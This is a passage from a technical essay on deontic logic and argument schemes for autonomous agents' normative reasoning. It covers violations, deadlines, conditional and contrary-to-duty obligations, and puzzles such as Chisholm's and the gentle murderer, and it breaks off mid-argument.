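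⟨{}, {`charged`}, {`dockFree`}, {}, {}⟩

The robot infers `charged` from `obliged(charged)`, and then `dockFree` from `charged`. There is one preferred extension and nothing conflicts with any fact, but the robot has no evidence about the dock.

Thomason does not think the conclusion about the coffee is wrong as a description of the most desirable outcome that the beliefs allow, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. His remedy is to combine each outcome with a plan, and to keep the combination only if everything in it follows from the agent's beliefs and the steps of the plan. Desires still determine which goals the agent considers, but they are no longer grounds for thinking it will achieve them. If the robot plans to drive to the dock and connect, the charged battery follows only if the robot believes, on grounds other than desire, that the dock is free. This requirement also rules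 out waiting for the umbrella, since waiting does not bring it.

### Prohibitions and the double negation

In this format, a prohibition of G is written as `obliged(not(G))`. Suppose a robot is forbidden to enter aisle four but enters it. Its facts are `obliged(not(inAisle4))` and `inAisle4`. To apply the violation scheme, the robot has to substitute `not(inAisle4)` for G, and the premises become `obliged(not(inAisle4))` and `not(not(inAisle4))`.

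The agent has `inAisle4` instead of such a double negation. The two mean the same to a human reader, but the algorithms treat them as unrelated labels. Neither negation scheme helps, because both can only attack conclusions, not support them. So even if facts are immune to attack, the agent has both the prohibition on being in the aisle and the fact that it is there, but still records no violation. This gap affects every prohibition of this form. It also prevents violations from triggering further duties, such as a duty to leave the aisle and report.

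One could add a scheme that infers `not(not(A))` from `A`. But that scheme would apply to its own conclusions, so the chaining would never stop, as with `notAccrue(A, A)`. A second violation scheme avoids this:

⟨{}, {`obliged(not(G))`, `G`}, {`violated(obliged(not(G)))`}, {}, {}⟩

With G as `inAisle4`, both premises are present, so the violation follows. The new record contradicts the honouring scheme's assumption that the agent has not violated the prohibition, as in the door example.

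### Obligations with deadlines

With these repairs, the robot at the cold store concludes from its camera that the door is open and records the violation. But the recorded violation defeats the honouring step, so the robot no longer concludes `shut`. If it takes its goals from the honouring scheme's conclusions, it loses the goal of shutting the door as soon as it sees that the door is open, which is when it needs that goal.

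The cause is that the schemes do not represent time. Suppose a courier agent must deliver a parcel by noon. At nine, `obliged(delivered)` and `not(delivered)` already yield a violation. If the agent delivers at one, `delivered` replaces `not(delivered)` in the knowledge base, which removes the violation's premise and therefore the violation. The agent is thus in violation before the deadline but has no recorded violation after delivering late. The 2008 paper explicitly leaves out the activation, maintenance and discharge of norms because these require temporal reasoning. Other designs of the period included deadlines. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) mentions N-2APL, a 2012 agent programming language that represents norms with deadlines and sanctions.

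Oren, who helped design the 2008 schemes, models the world as a set of states in *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning* (2013). Transitions between states depend on what all the agents do. A path is an infinite sequence of states, representing one way events could unfold. Each obligation has a target, the agent who must comply; a creditor, the agent or group that wants the target to comply; and a deadline.

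An achievement obligation requires the target to bring about some state of affairs *x* before a deadline *d*. Let V be the proposition that the target has violated this obligation, and let P be the proposition that it has permission not to bring about *x*. The obligation is then the formula

A[(¬V ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*x*) U ((¬*x* ∧ *d* ∧ ¬P ∧ V) ∨ (¬*x* ∧ *d* ∧ P ∧ ¬V) ∨ (*x* ∧ ¬V))]

Here A means "on every path", and φ U ψ means that ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every point before it. For the parcel, *x* is delivery and *d* is noon. Until one of them occurs, there is no violation, so the agent is not in breach at nine. If noon comes first and the agent has no permission to leave the parcel undelivered, V becomes true. If the agent has that permission, or delivery comes first, V stays false.

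The formula specifies how the violation marker must behave, but it is less convincing as a definition of obligation. In any state where *x* holds and V does not, the last alternative holds, so the formula is true whether or not anyone imposed a duty. For example, everyone whose parcel has arrived counts as obliged to deliver it. This is harmless for detecting violations, but an agent could not list its duties by checking which formulas are true.

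A maintenance obligation, such as a speed limit that applies until the end of a shift, requires the target to keep *x* true until the deadline. In each state before the deadline, either *x* holds or the target is in violation, unless it has permission. The published formula does not exclude violation (V) from states in which *x* holds. Adding ¬V to that case ensures that the robot is not in violation while it keeps to the limit. A prohibition on *x* is a maintenance obligation to keep ¬*x* true. Because the model uses classical logic, ¬¬*x* is equivalent to *x*, so the gap with double negation does not arise.

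The violation proposition is labelled with the creditor, target, state of affairs and deadline. If a courier owes the same delivery to a shop by noon and to a customer by six, missing the noon deadline violates only the obligation to the shop. The 2008 predicate `violated(obliged(delivered))` could not distinguish the two obligations.

Wishful thinking does not arise in the 2013 model either, because the model has no honouring scheme. An obligation represents its creditor's preference for paths without a violation over paths with one, and separate schemes use such preferences to compare courses of action. The model includes both paths on which the agent complies and paths on which it doesn't, and neither kind affects what is true in the current state.

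Oren's treatment of obligations after the deadline is more debatable. An achievement obligation lapses at its deadline, whether or not the target has met it. This suits an obligation to deliver a wedding cake, which is of little use the next day, but not an obligation to repay a debt. Oren notes that other work requires the target to fulfil the obligation even after violating it, and leaves that interpretation for later. Violations do not persist either. V marks only the moment of the breach, so an agent that has to account at one o'clock for a breach at noon must look back along the path to find it.

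A designer could add deadlines to the 2008 format without adopting the whole model by writing `obliged(G, D)` for an obligation to achieve G by time D, and `metBy(G, D)` to mean that G came about in time. The honouring scheme would then conclude `metBy(G, D)`, and the violation scheme would require `not(metBy(G, D))`, which the agent would add only once D had passed. At nine the courier could hold both `metBy(delivered, noon)` and `not(delivered)`, since these no longer conflict, and it would keep its goal. A delivery at one would not erase the violation, because the courier would still have missed the noon deadline. After the deadline, beliefs would still have to take priority over obligations, because otherwise the honouring scheme could attack the fact that the parcel was late. Before the deadline, the courier would still need a plan for delivering the parcel, since the obligation alone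 is no reason to believe that it will arrive.

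## Conditional obligations through modus ponens

In the examples so far, the agent simply had its obligations. But most norms create an obligation only when some condition holds. For example, a customer owes the price of something only after buying it. The 2008 paper handles such norms with a general scheme named after modus ponens, the rule of logic that infers B from A and "if A then B":

⟨{}, {`A`, `implies(A, B)`}, {`B`}, {}, {}⟩

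In `implies(A, B)`, B can be any predicate, including an obligation. An agent that buys supplies for an office can store the customer's duty as `implies(bought, obliged(paid))`. Once it has the fact `bought`, it concludes `obliged(paid)`.

### Two kinds of detachment

Logicians call this step detachment because it separates an obligation from its condition. In *factual detachment*, the condition is a fact. For example, you ought to pay if you buy, and you have bought, so you ought to pay. In *deontic detachment*, the condition is itself only obligatory. For example, you ought to pay if you buy, and you ought to buy, so you ought to pay.

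The scheme seems to allow only factual detachment, since its premise is `A` and not `obliged(A)`. But the honouring scheme adds obligatory states to the knowledge base, and modus ponens can then use them. Suppose the office agent must buy paper when the supply runs low. It has the fact `paperLow` and the norms `implies(paperLow, obliged(bought))` and `implies(bought, obliged(paid))`. It reasons as follows:

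1. From `paperLow` and the first norm, it infers `obliged(bought)`, by factual detachment.
2. By the honouring scheme, it infers `bought`.
3. From `bought` and the second norm, it infers `obliged(paid)`.
4. By the honouring scheme again, it infers `paid`.

Steps 2 and 3 together amount to deontic detachment. They help the agent plan, because it knows before ordering anything that it will need money. However, `obliged(paid)` looks the same whether the agent has bought the paper or only ought to buy it. If the agent passes its obligations to a planner as a plain list, the planner may pay a supplier for paper that nobody has ordered.

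*Deontic Logic with Defeasible Detachment* (1995), a doctoral dissertation, divides deontic logics into those that allow only factual detachment, only deontic detachment, or both. It concludes that logics with only one of these rules cannot justify rejecting the other, and that logics with both typically place temporal restrictions on obligations. The 2008 schemes have both rules but no temporal restriction, which the deadlines proposed at the end of the last section would add. With deadlines, the honouring scheme concludes `metBy(bought, friday)` instead of `bought`, so a norm whose condition is `bought` has no effect until the purchase is made. A designer who wants deontic detachment for a particular norm can write its condition as `metBy(bought, friday)`.

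Deontic detachment is riskier when the first duty belongs to someone else. Suppose a supplier ought to deliver the paper, and the office ought to pay if the supplier delivers. The predicate `obliged(delivered)` does not name the agent who has the duty, so the office agent assumes that the supplier will deliver and concludes that the office ought to pay. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) lists as an open challenge when agents may assume that others comply with their norms, and compares this to the assumption in game theory that other players are rational. Under the 2008 schemes, an agent assumes by default that everyone complies. It would be safer to name the responsible agent in each obligation and let an agent apply the honouring scheme to another party's duties only when it has evidence that the party is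 reliable.

### When the first duty is not met

Suppose the office agent learns that it failed to buy the paper, so `not(bought)` is a fact. As in the repair of the last section, beliefs take priority over conclusions from the honouring scheme, so the agent records a violation of `obliged(bought)` and rejects `bought`. The second use of modus ponens then lacks a premise. Although nothing attacks `obliged(paid)` directly, it loses its support, and so does `paid`. This result is correct, since the agent has neglected its duty to buy but owes no money.

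This result is harder to get in a logic that derives new conditional obligations from old ones. Parent and van der Torre (2017) compare several such derivation patterns in *Detachment in Normative Systems*. Let O(*b* | *a*) mean that *b* is obligatory given *a*. Plain transitivity combines O(paid | bought) and O(bought | paperLow) into O(paid | paperLow). Many logics also let one add to a condition, as long as the obligation can still be fulfilled. This yields O(paid | paperLow and not bought), so an office that never bought the paper must still pay for it.

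Their alternative, aggregative transitivity, concludes O(bought and paid | paperLow). The agent cannot fulfil this combined obligation if it has not bought the paper, so the restriction on strengthening now blocks the bad inference. In *Aggregative Deontic Detachment for Normative Reasoning*, the same two logicians describe the pattern as keeping track of previously detached obligations. It works only if an obligation to buy and pay does not imply an obligation to pay, since otherwise the separate obligation to pay returns. This condition also rules out reasonable inferences. For example, a courier who ought to deliver a parcel and obtain a signature could not conclude that he ought to deliver the parcel. The 2008 schemes avoid the problem without this drawback, because they derive only unconditional obligations and the agent recalculates them when the facts change.

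Beirlaen and Straßer (2018), in *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations*, also derive only unconditional obligations, but they build detachment into the arguments. An argument for an obligation can combine a conditional obligation with either a fact or another argument for an obligation. An agent can therefore see from the argument which kind of detachment produced it, for example whether a duty to pay rests on a purchase or only on a duty to purchase.

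Beirlaen and Straßer's system also separates what happens to be true from what is settled, meaning that nobody can change it. For example, it may be settled that a book's due date has passed or that a victim is dead. If the agent has not bought the paper but still can, the duties to buy it and to pay for it both stand. If it is settled that the agent will not buy the paper, this attacks the argument for buying and every argument built on it, so both duties disappear. The 2008 schemes handle the first case worse, because `not(bought)` removes the duty to pay even when the agent is about to place the order, but they handle the second better, because they keep the duty to buy and record its violation. Beirlaen and Straßer drop that duty because it can no longer guide action. Parent and van der Torre, by contrast, require every deontic logic to preserve an obligation when someone violates it,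 which an agent needs if it has to report its failures.

A chain of duties can also lead back to its starting point. In an example that Beirlaen and Straßer adapt from earlier work, a host who invites Peggy should invite Quincy, and if he invites Quincy he should invite Ruth. But if he invites Ruth he should not invite Peggy, because Ruth and Peggy do not get along. He has already sent Peggy's invitation and cannot withdraw it. Their basic system drops the duty not to invite Peggy and concludes that he ought to invite Quincy and Ruth. Their more cautious version rejects any duty that leads to a violated one, so he has no duty to invite Quincy or Ruth.

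Parent and van der Torre find no consensus on this puzzle, but they mention a further reading on which the duty not to invite Peggy still holds and inviting her was therefore a violation. The repaired 2008 schemes reach this conclusion too early. The host has invited only Peggy, and the schemes treat Ruth as invited because he ought to invite her, so the violation is only predicted. To avoid reporting it as having already happened, the agent should record a violation as actual only if both premises of the violation scheme hold before it applies the honouring scheme.

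### Laws of nature and norms

The predicate `implies` can also express how the world works. A dispatch agent might store `implies(byAir, arrivesTonight)`, meaning that parcels sent by air arrive the same night. The modus ponens scheme applies to this regularity exactly as it applies to a norm.

Suppose the agent ought to send a parcel by air but knows that it will not arrive tonight, because the destination airport is closed. The honouring scheme yields `byAir`, and modus ponens then yields `arrivesTonight`, but the fact `not(arrivesTonight)` defeats this second conclusion. Nothing attacks `byAir`, because no scheme lets the agent infer a missing cause from a missing effect. The agent therefore accepts that the parcel will go by air, that parcels sent by air arrive tonight, and that this parcel will not. These three claims cannot all be true if the regularity has no exceptions.

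Adding backward reasoning to the scheme would fix this case but produce mistakes about norms. If a customer has not paid, it does not follow that she bought nothing. Conditional obligations and settled regularities therefore need different predicates. Beirlaen and Straßer use a different arrow for each. In their system, the closed airport and the regularity together imply that the parcel cannot go by air, which defeats the obligation to send it that way.

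They also allow an obligation to extend to whatever fulfilling it makes inevitable. If a builder ought to drill a hole, and drilling inevitably makes noise, then he ought to make noise. They note the even odder result that once any obligation exists, every settled fact becomes obligatory too. They suggest that using a weaker kind of implication for these inferences can prevent this. The 2008 schemes handle the drilling example better because they add the noise to the knowledge base as a consequence of drilling, not as a further duty.

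A conditional duty also has to have `obliged` inside the conditional. If a designer instead writes `obliged(implies(bought, paid))`, the honouring scheme yields `implies(bought, paid)`, and an agent that has bought something concludes that it will pay but never acquires the obligation to pay. If it doesn't pay, the violation scheme doesn't match, because the agent does not have `not(implies(bought, paid))`.

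### Exceptions to a conditional duty

Suppose the office buys a printer that turns out to be faulty, and its rules forbid paying for faulty goods. The designer needs a norm with two conditions, but `implies` takes only one. A general scheme for joining any two conditions would make the chaining endless, so she writes one for this case:

⟨{}, {`bought`, `faulty`}, {`boughtFaulty`}, {}, {}⟩

She then adds the norm `implies(boughtFaulty, obliged(not(paid)))`. Given `bought` and `faulty`, the agent detaches both `obliged(paid)` and `obliged(not(paid))`. The honouring scheme turns these into `paid` and `not(paid)`, which gives two preferred extensions. In the extension where the agent withholds payment, it also records a violation of its duty to pay. Ranking the second norm above the first could make the agent withhold payment, but it would still record a violation, even though there is none if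 the fault is an exception to that duty.

The modus ponens scheme has no defaults for an exception to contradict, and the 2008 paper gives no scheme that undercuts it. A designer can keep `implies` for regularities and write `norm(A, G)` for a rule that makes G obligatory when A holds, with its own scheme:

⟨{`not(exception(A, G))`}, {`A`, `norm(A, G)`}, {`obliged(G)`}, {}, {}⟩

Another scheme infers `exception(bought, paid)` from `bought` and `faulty`. The agent then does not detach the duty to pay, so it has one extension and no violation. If an inspector later shows that the fault report was mistaken, the exception no longer holds and the duty to pay applies again.

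Some exceptions should hold only while the agent uses them properly. In an example from Parent and van der Torre, you should not take a child's unattended bike, but if a neighbour collapses, you should take it and go for help. If you are not going for help, the prohibition still applies. In the repaired format, the scheme for this exception can have `goingForHelp` as a default, so the exception lapses when the agent has `not(goingForHelp)`.

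These repairs require the designer to write every exception by hand. Beirlaen and Straßer instead compute exceptions from the conditions of the norms. In their example, someone making carrot soup ought to buy fennel if there are carrots in the garden, but ought not to if there are both carrots and celery, because celery can replace the fennel. The second condition implies the first but not the reverse, so it is more specific. In the version of their system that takes specificity into account, the argument against buying fennel attacks the argument for buying it, but not vice versa, so the cook ought not to buy fennel. They also reject unrestricted strengthening of conditions because it would extend the duty to buy fennel to a garden with celery.

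Parent and van der Torre require only a weak form of factual detachment, in which a norm must produce its obligation when its condition is the *only* thing given. This allows for exceptions, since further facts may remove the obligation. However, the logics they then study also satisfy an optional principle that adding facts never removes an obligation, so these logics allow no exceptions. They defend this choice by arguing that logics with exceptions should be built on top of logics without them. An agent that must act under norms like the office's needs the logic with exceptions as well.

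Resolving conflicts by specificity alone can treat a violation as an exception. Suppose vans ought to stay out of a yard, but a van that is in the yard ought to be there with its lights on. The second norm has the more specific condition, and being in the yard with lights on is incompatible with staying out. If a van is in the yard but could still leave, Beirlaen and Straßer's specificity rule cancels its obligation to stay out, so any van that breaks the first norm is released from it.

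Parent and van der Torre discuss a condition that prevents this. A more specific norm overrides a general one only if the general duty could still be fulfilled under the specific condition. Someone eating asparagus can still avoid using her fingers, so a rule that asparagus is finger food can create an exception to ordinary table manners. But a van cannot be both in the yard and out of it, so the rule about lights creates no exception, and the van remains in violation.

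## Duties that arise when another duty is violated

A van that has broken the rule to stay out of the yard must still keep its lights on while it is there. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that arises because someone has violated another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives two examples: if you have hurt a friend, you should apologise to her, and if you return library books late, you must pay a fine. The 2008 paper mentions such duties only in one bracketed sentence, where it claims that the modus ponens scheme, together with the predicate for violations, makes them easy to represent.

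Suppose the robot at the cold store must report any failure to keep the door shut. The designer stores the norm `implies(violated(obliged(shut)), obliged(reported))`. Once the robot has recorded the violation, modus ponens yields `obliged(reported)`, and the honouring scheme adds `reported`.

The duty to report arises only when a violation is recorded, so the claim in brackets depends on two of the earlier repairs. The agent must settle its beliefs before it applies the honouring scheme, and it needs the second violation scheme for prohibitions.

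The designer can make the duty to report depend on the violation or, by writing `implies(not(shut), obliged(reported))`, on the open door. The two versions differ when staff exempt the robot from keeping the door shut during loading. An open door is then no violation, so only the second version requires a report.

Some contrary-to-duty obligations must be met before the violation occurs. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, if a woman will not keep her promise to a man, she ought to call him. An agent that records only actual violations would acquire this duty too late, so a norm about calling ahead needs a separate predicate for violations the agent expects.

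### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published what became the standard test case:

1. Jones ought to go to the aid of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others, but standard deontic logic cannot preserve both features. Let *h* mean that Jones goes to help and *t* that he tells his neighbours. The most direct translation is O*h*, O(*h* → *t*), ¬*h* → O¬*t* and ¬*h*. The first two formulas imply O*t*, because Jones goes in every acceptable world and tells his neighbours in every acceptable world where he goes. The last two imply O¬*t*. Since the logic excludes conflicting obligations, the set is inconsistent.

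Translating one of the conditionals differently avoids the contradiction but makes that conditional redundant. If the second sentence is *h* → O*t*, it follows from ¬*h*, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true in classical logic. If the third is O(¬*h* → ¬*t*), it follows from O*h*, because Jones goes in every acceptable world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that giving up the axiom against conflicts does not help either. O*t* and O¬*t* still follow, although the four sentences do not seem to describe a dilemma, and in the usual systems any dilemma leads to deontic explosion.

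In the 2008 format, the four sentences become four entries in the agent's knowledge base:

- `obliged(helps)`
- `implies(helps, obliged(tells))`
- `implies(not(helps), obliged(not(tells)))`
- `not(helps)`

With the repairs in place, the calculation runs as follows:

1. From `obliged(helps)` and `not(helps)`, the violation scheme yields `violated(obliged(helps))`.
2. From `not(helps)` and the third entry, modus ponens yields `obliged(not(tells))`.
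3. The honouring scheme would yield `helps`, but the recorded violation and the fact `not(helps)` both defeat this. The duty to tell depends on `helps`, so it has no support.
4. The honouring scheme yields `not(tells)`.

In the only preferred extension, Jones had a duty to go, has violated it, and ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming. The entries are also independent of one another, because `implies` is an ordinary predicate that the agent has to be given, and no scheme lets the agent infer `implies(helps, obliged(tells))` from `not(helps)`. The 2008 paper's claim holds up well on this test.

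Without the repairs, a second preferred extension exists, in which Jones goes and ought to tell his neighbours. It misdescribes the facts but correctly describes what Jones should have done. José Carmo and Andrew Jones built this distinction into a logic with two kinds of obligation, which the encyclopedia treats as perhaps the most sophisticated solution of its type. An ideal obligation depends on what is fixed whatever the agents decide, and an actual obligation also takes into account what they have decided. In the encyclopedia's example, someone promises to help a friend on Friday, decides not to, and will see her on Saturday. His ideal obligation is to keep the promise and not apologise, but since he has decided to break it, his actual obligation is to apologise.

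The encyclopedia makes two objections to this. First, "ought" does not seem to be ambiguous in this way, since both duties look like ordinary obligations in force at different times. Second, Carmo and Jones do not make clear which kind of obligation should guide action. It cannot be both, because nobody can both apologise and not apologise. An agent with the repaired schemes can recover the ideal more simply. It can remove `not(helps)` and repeat the calculation to find what Jones should have done, without introducing a second sense of "ought".

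### The gentle murderer

James Forrester's 1984 puzzle looks similar but depends on a different principle. Suppose Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Smith does murder Jones, so he ought to murder him gently. But a gentle murder is a murder, so he ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first premise. In the derivation in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (2023), the last inference relies on the rule that whatever an obligatory act entails is also obligatory. Standard deontic logic includes this rule, because if Smith murders gently in every acceptable world, he murders in every acceptable world.

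Deriving the contradiction also requires a way to detach the duty to be gentle. *Reply to “Forrester's Paradox”* (1986) gives the second rule as a single obligation covering the whole conditional: it is obligatory that, if Smith murders Jones, he murders him gently. Forrester therefore needs what the reply calls a principle for adverbial detachment.

The 2008 schemes include the detachment but not the rule about entailment. Suppose the agent has `obliged(not(murders))`, `implies(murders, obliged(murdersGently))`, the fact `murders`, and a scheme that infers `murders` from `murdersGently`. It records a violation of the prohibition, detaches `obliged(murdersGently)` and uses the honouring scheme to add `murdersGently`. The scheme about gentle murder then yields `murders`, which the agent already had as a fact. Nothing yields `obliged(murders)`, so there is no contradiction, and the agent keeps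 both the prohibition and the record of its violation.

If specific norms always overrode general ones, the rule about gentleness could cancel the prohibition on murder, and the rule about lights could release the van from its duty to stay out of the yard. Tan (2013), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, warns that resolving conflicts this way may interfere with the violability of norms.

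Without the rule about entailment, however, an agent can miss a duty that arises from a breach. Suppose a robot ought to file a signed report, and another norm requires anyone who breaches a duty to file a report to tell the supervisor. The robot files nothing. It has `obliged(signedReport)` but cannot derive `obliged(report)`, so the norm about the supervisor never applies. The robot may also fail to detect that it has breached its duty to file a signed report, because it cannot infer `not(signedReport)` from `not(report)` unless the designer adds a scheme for that inference.

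The drawback for planning is smaller. If the robot can still file the report and a confidentiality rule forbids reports, it infers `signedReport` by the honouring scheme, and `report` from `signedReport`. It also infers `not(report)` from the prohibition, so it finds the conflict without deriving a duty to file a report.

A designer who wants more could add a defeasible version of the missing rule:

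⟨{`not(obliged(not(B)))`}, {`obliged(A)`, `entails(A, B)`}, {`obliged(B)`}, {}, {}⟩

This gives the robot its duty to file a report, unless reports are also prohibited. In Forrester's case, the prohibition on murder contradicts the default, so no duty to murder follows. But the scheme fails where nobody has stated the prohibition. Mopping up a spill entails that there is a spill, so a cleaning robot that ought to mop up a spill would conclude that there ought to be one, unless some norm explicitly forbids spills.

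### Keeping the promise and apologising

In the broken promise example, an agent has a duty to keep its promise and, after breaking it, a duty to apologise. Most deontic logics let one combine two obligations into one, so the agent must both keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it. This combined obligation is logically consistent, but nobody would accept it as advice. Prakken and Sergot introduced this problem and called it the pragmatic oddity.

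*Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions* (2018) separates the duties by following an earlier suggestion that the first sentence of a case like Chisholm's expresses an obligation that holds only in ideal circumstances. When circumstances are no longer ideal, the plain duty to keep the promise cannot be derived, so it cannot be combined with the duty to apologise.

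Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo (2021), in *A Defeasible Deontic Logic for Pragmatic Oddity*, see nothing odd in a violated duty and the duty arising from its violation both being in force. They object to combining the two into a single obligation, because nobody could comply with it. The simplest remedy is never to combine obligations, but they consider that too drastic. The 2008 schemes follow this remedy by default, since none of them combines obligations. Governatori and his colleagues instead adopt a proposal by Parent and van der Torre and allow two obligations to be combined only if neither depends on the violation of the other.

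Leaving out the combination rule does not protect an agent that passes its obligations to a planner. Given both `obliged(keptPromise)` and `obliged(apologised)`, a planner that must satisfy every obligation will fail, because no plan can satisfy both. The honouring scheme offers some protection, because a violated obligation no longer yields a predicted state. If the agent takes its goals from these predicted states, only the apology remains as a goal.

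This is the wrong result for the robot at the cold store, which should both shut the door and report that it was open. Whether it is odd for an agent to have two such duties at once depends on whether it can still do what the first one required. By Saturday it is too late to keep Friday's promise, but an open door can usually still be shut. With the dated predicates proposed earlier, a duty to have the door shut by ten o'clock stops being a goal when ten o'clock passes, and the designer can add a norm that creates a new duty to shut it as soon as possible.

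### Chains of reparation

The logic that Governatori and colleagues extend is defeasible deontic logic, a system of rules in which an obligation is provable if some applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule for the opposite loses to a stronger one. A rule can have a chain of duties as its conclusion, joined by the operator ⊗. The chain *a* ⊗ *b* means that *a* is obligatory and that, if *a* fails, *b* becomes obligatory and compensates for the violation. For example, a courier company might adopt this rule:

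accepted ⇒ onTime ⊗ refund ⊗ freeDelivery

A courier that accepts a parcel ought to deliver it on time. The duty to refund the fee can be derived only if one can prove both that on-time delivery was obligatory and that it did not happen. If the courier pays the refund, no further duty arises. If one can prove that the courier has not paid, it owes the customer a free delivery. If it fails to provide that too, nothing compensates for the violation, and the courier has not complied with the norm.

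The same structure determines which obligations can be combined. To prove a single obligation to deliver on time and refund the fee, we must first prove each duty separately, and neither duty may appear in the proof after the failure of the other. But the duty to refund comes from the chain, so it can appear only after the late delivery. The combined obligation is therefore not provable.

If the courier also has a separate rule to refund everyone's fee this week, the duty to refund follows from that rule without any reference to the late delivery, so it can now be combined with the duty to deliver on time. This holds even when the parcel is already late and nobody can meet the combined obligation, because the test is whether one duty depends on the violation of the other, not whether both can still be met.

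It can be hard to tell from the rules that one duty depends on the violation of another. Suppose a courier ought to deliver by noon and ought to phone the customer. The customer has asked not to be disturbed, and a stronger rule forbids phoning such customers, but the company suspends such requests when a delivery is late. There is no rule that a late courier ought to phone, yet the duty to phone holds only because the delivery is late. The proof has to establish the lateness before it can dismiss the prohibition on phoning, so the restriction still blocks the combined obligation to deliver by noon and phone.

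Governatori and colleagues also define independence without referring to the order of steps in a proof. An obligation is independent of a violation if one can still prove it after deleting the violation from the facts, along with every rule that could establish the violation. They show that, when the facts are consistent, this condition holds exactly when there is a proof in which the violation does not appear before the obligation. Checking a given combined obligation takes polynomial time. An agent could not list every combination, because *n* duties have about 2*ⁿ* of them, but it seldom needs more than the few its rules mention.

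The 2008 schemes can reproduce the courier's duties with three norms:

- `implies(accepted, obliged(onTime))`
- `implies(violated(obliged(onTime)), obliged(refund))`
- `implies(violated(obliged(refund)), obliged(freeDelivery))`

(The obligations need deadlines, or the courier would owe a refund as soon as it accepted the parcel.) What these norms leave out is the information that a refund makes up for the delay. After the courier pays, `violated(obliged(onTime))` remains in the knowledge base exactly as before. To represent compensation, the designer could store `settles(refund, onTime)` and add this scheme:

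⟨{}, {`violated(obliged(A))`, `settles(B, A)`, `B`}, {`settled(obliged(A))`}, {}, {}⟩

The agent should apply it before the honouring scheme, or the mere duty to pay the refund would settle the delay.

### Arguments that a norm does not apply

Van Berkel and Straßer (2022), in *Reasoning With and About Norms in Logical Argumentation*, approach Chisholm's case by constructing arguments about the norms themselves. They start from input/output logic, in which facts are inputs that trigger norms and obligations are the outputs. A norm is a pair: (*h*, *t*) means that *t* is obligatory given *h*, and (⊤, *h*) means that *h* is obligatory unconditionally. Constraints specify what the obligations must be consistent with. To find out what Jones should do now, we take ¬*h* both as a fact and as a constraint, so that no duty in the result requires him to have gone. Four arguments matter:

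- *a*: given the fact ¬*h* and the norm (¬*h*, ¬*t*), Jones ought not to tell.
- *b*: given the constraint ¬*h*, the norm (⊤, *h*) does not apply.
- *c*: given the norm (⊤, *h*), Jones ought to go.
- *d*: given the norms (⊤, *h*) and (*h*, *t*), Jones ought to tell.

Argument *b* is obtained by reversing *c*. The norm (⊤, *h*) would make *h* obligatory, which is inconsistent with the constraint ¬*h*. The calculus therefore lets one keep the constraint as a reason and conclude that the norm is inapplicable. When several norms together produce an inconsistency, the same step yields an argument against each norm, with the other norms among that argument's reasons.

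An argument that a norm does not apply attacks every argument that uses the norm, so *b* attacks *c* and *d*. Nothing attacks *b*. The accepted arguments are *a* and *b*, and Jones ought not to tell his neighbours. Argument *b* also explains why he has no duty to tell them despite *d*, since it identifies which norm does not apply and why.

Van Berkel and Straßer prove two correspondences between their deontic argument calculi and input/output logic. First, an argument from given facts and norms to an obligation exists exactly when the matching input/output logic derives that obligation from them. Second, each of the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the constraints corresponds to a stable extension, and each stable extension comes from such a set. A stable extension is a conflict-free set of arguments that attacks every argument outside it. The arguments can therefore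 be used to explain the results of an established logic without changing those results. The proofs do not establish whether that logic gives the right answers.

In Chisholm's case, the answer depends heavily on the constraint. If we keep ¬*h* as a fact but drop the constraint, we get three maximal consistent sets of norms. One requires Jones to go and to tell, another to go and not to tell, and the third only not to tell. The second is an instance of the pragmatic oddity, and the constraint removes it.

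But the constraint also removes the duty to go, because Jones is not going. His violation thus counts as a reason why the norm does not apply to him, just as a genuine exemption would. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) similarly requires derived obligations to be consistent with the facts. It discusses a manager who ought to review a budget and, if she does, ought to submit it for approval. Both methods are suited to working out what to do next. To detect the violation, an agent using van Berkel and Straßer's calculus could first derive its obligations without the fact ¬*h* and then compare them with what happened. The repaired 2008 schemes keep the duty to go and record the violation in the same calculation.

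Van Berkel and Straßer's method has a clearer advantage when fulfilling one duty triggers a second that conflicts with a third. Suppose a delivery robot ought to leave a parcel at the night desk and, if it does, ought to ring the bell. It also ought not to ring the bell. The 2008 schemes produce two extensions. The robot leaves the parcel in both but rings the bell in only one. Van Berkel and Straßer report that an approach based on ASPIC+ with a defeasible modus ponens rule also leaves such a first duty unchallenged. Their own calculus adds an argument that the norm about leaving the parcel does not apply, because following it would trigger a duty that the robot ought not to perform. The robot can then consider taking the parcel elsewhere. Leaving it at the desk and ringing the bell may still be better, since a customer waiting for medicine would probably accept the noise to get it.

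### Compensation, second best and punishment

A seller who delivers late must give a refund, someone who commits murder must do it gently, and a borrower who keeps a library book past its due date must pay a fine. One could write all three norms in the form `implies(violated(obliged(A)), obliged(B))`, but the duties they create have different effects. The refund is meant to make up for the late delivery. Gentleness makes the murder less bad but compensates nobody. The fine punishes the borrower, who must still return the book.

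The operator ⊗ suits the refund, which compensates for a violation. If we used it to chain gentle murder after the duty not to murder in Forrester's rules, we would imply that murdering gently makes up for the murder. Defeasible deontic logic also lets us write two separate rules, one against murder and one that requires gentleness given a murder, without implying compensation. The fine is also better written as a separate rule, because a borrower who regarded it as compensation would see no reason to prefer returning the book on time.

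Second-best duties cause trouble even in logics designed for them. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, finds a fault in the most recent version of Carmo and Jones's system, published in 2022. A student can get an A, B, C, D or F. Assume that if the grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and that if it is C or D, it ought to be C. The argument then has four steps:

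1. In the system, only the part of an obligation that is possible in a given context matters. So if the grade is A or B, it ought to be A or C, and the same holds if it is C or D.
2. What is obligatory in two contexts is obligatory when they are joined. So if the grade is A, B, C or D, it ought to be A or C.
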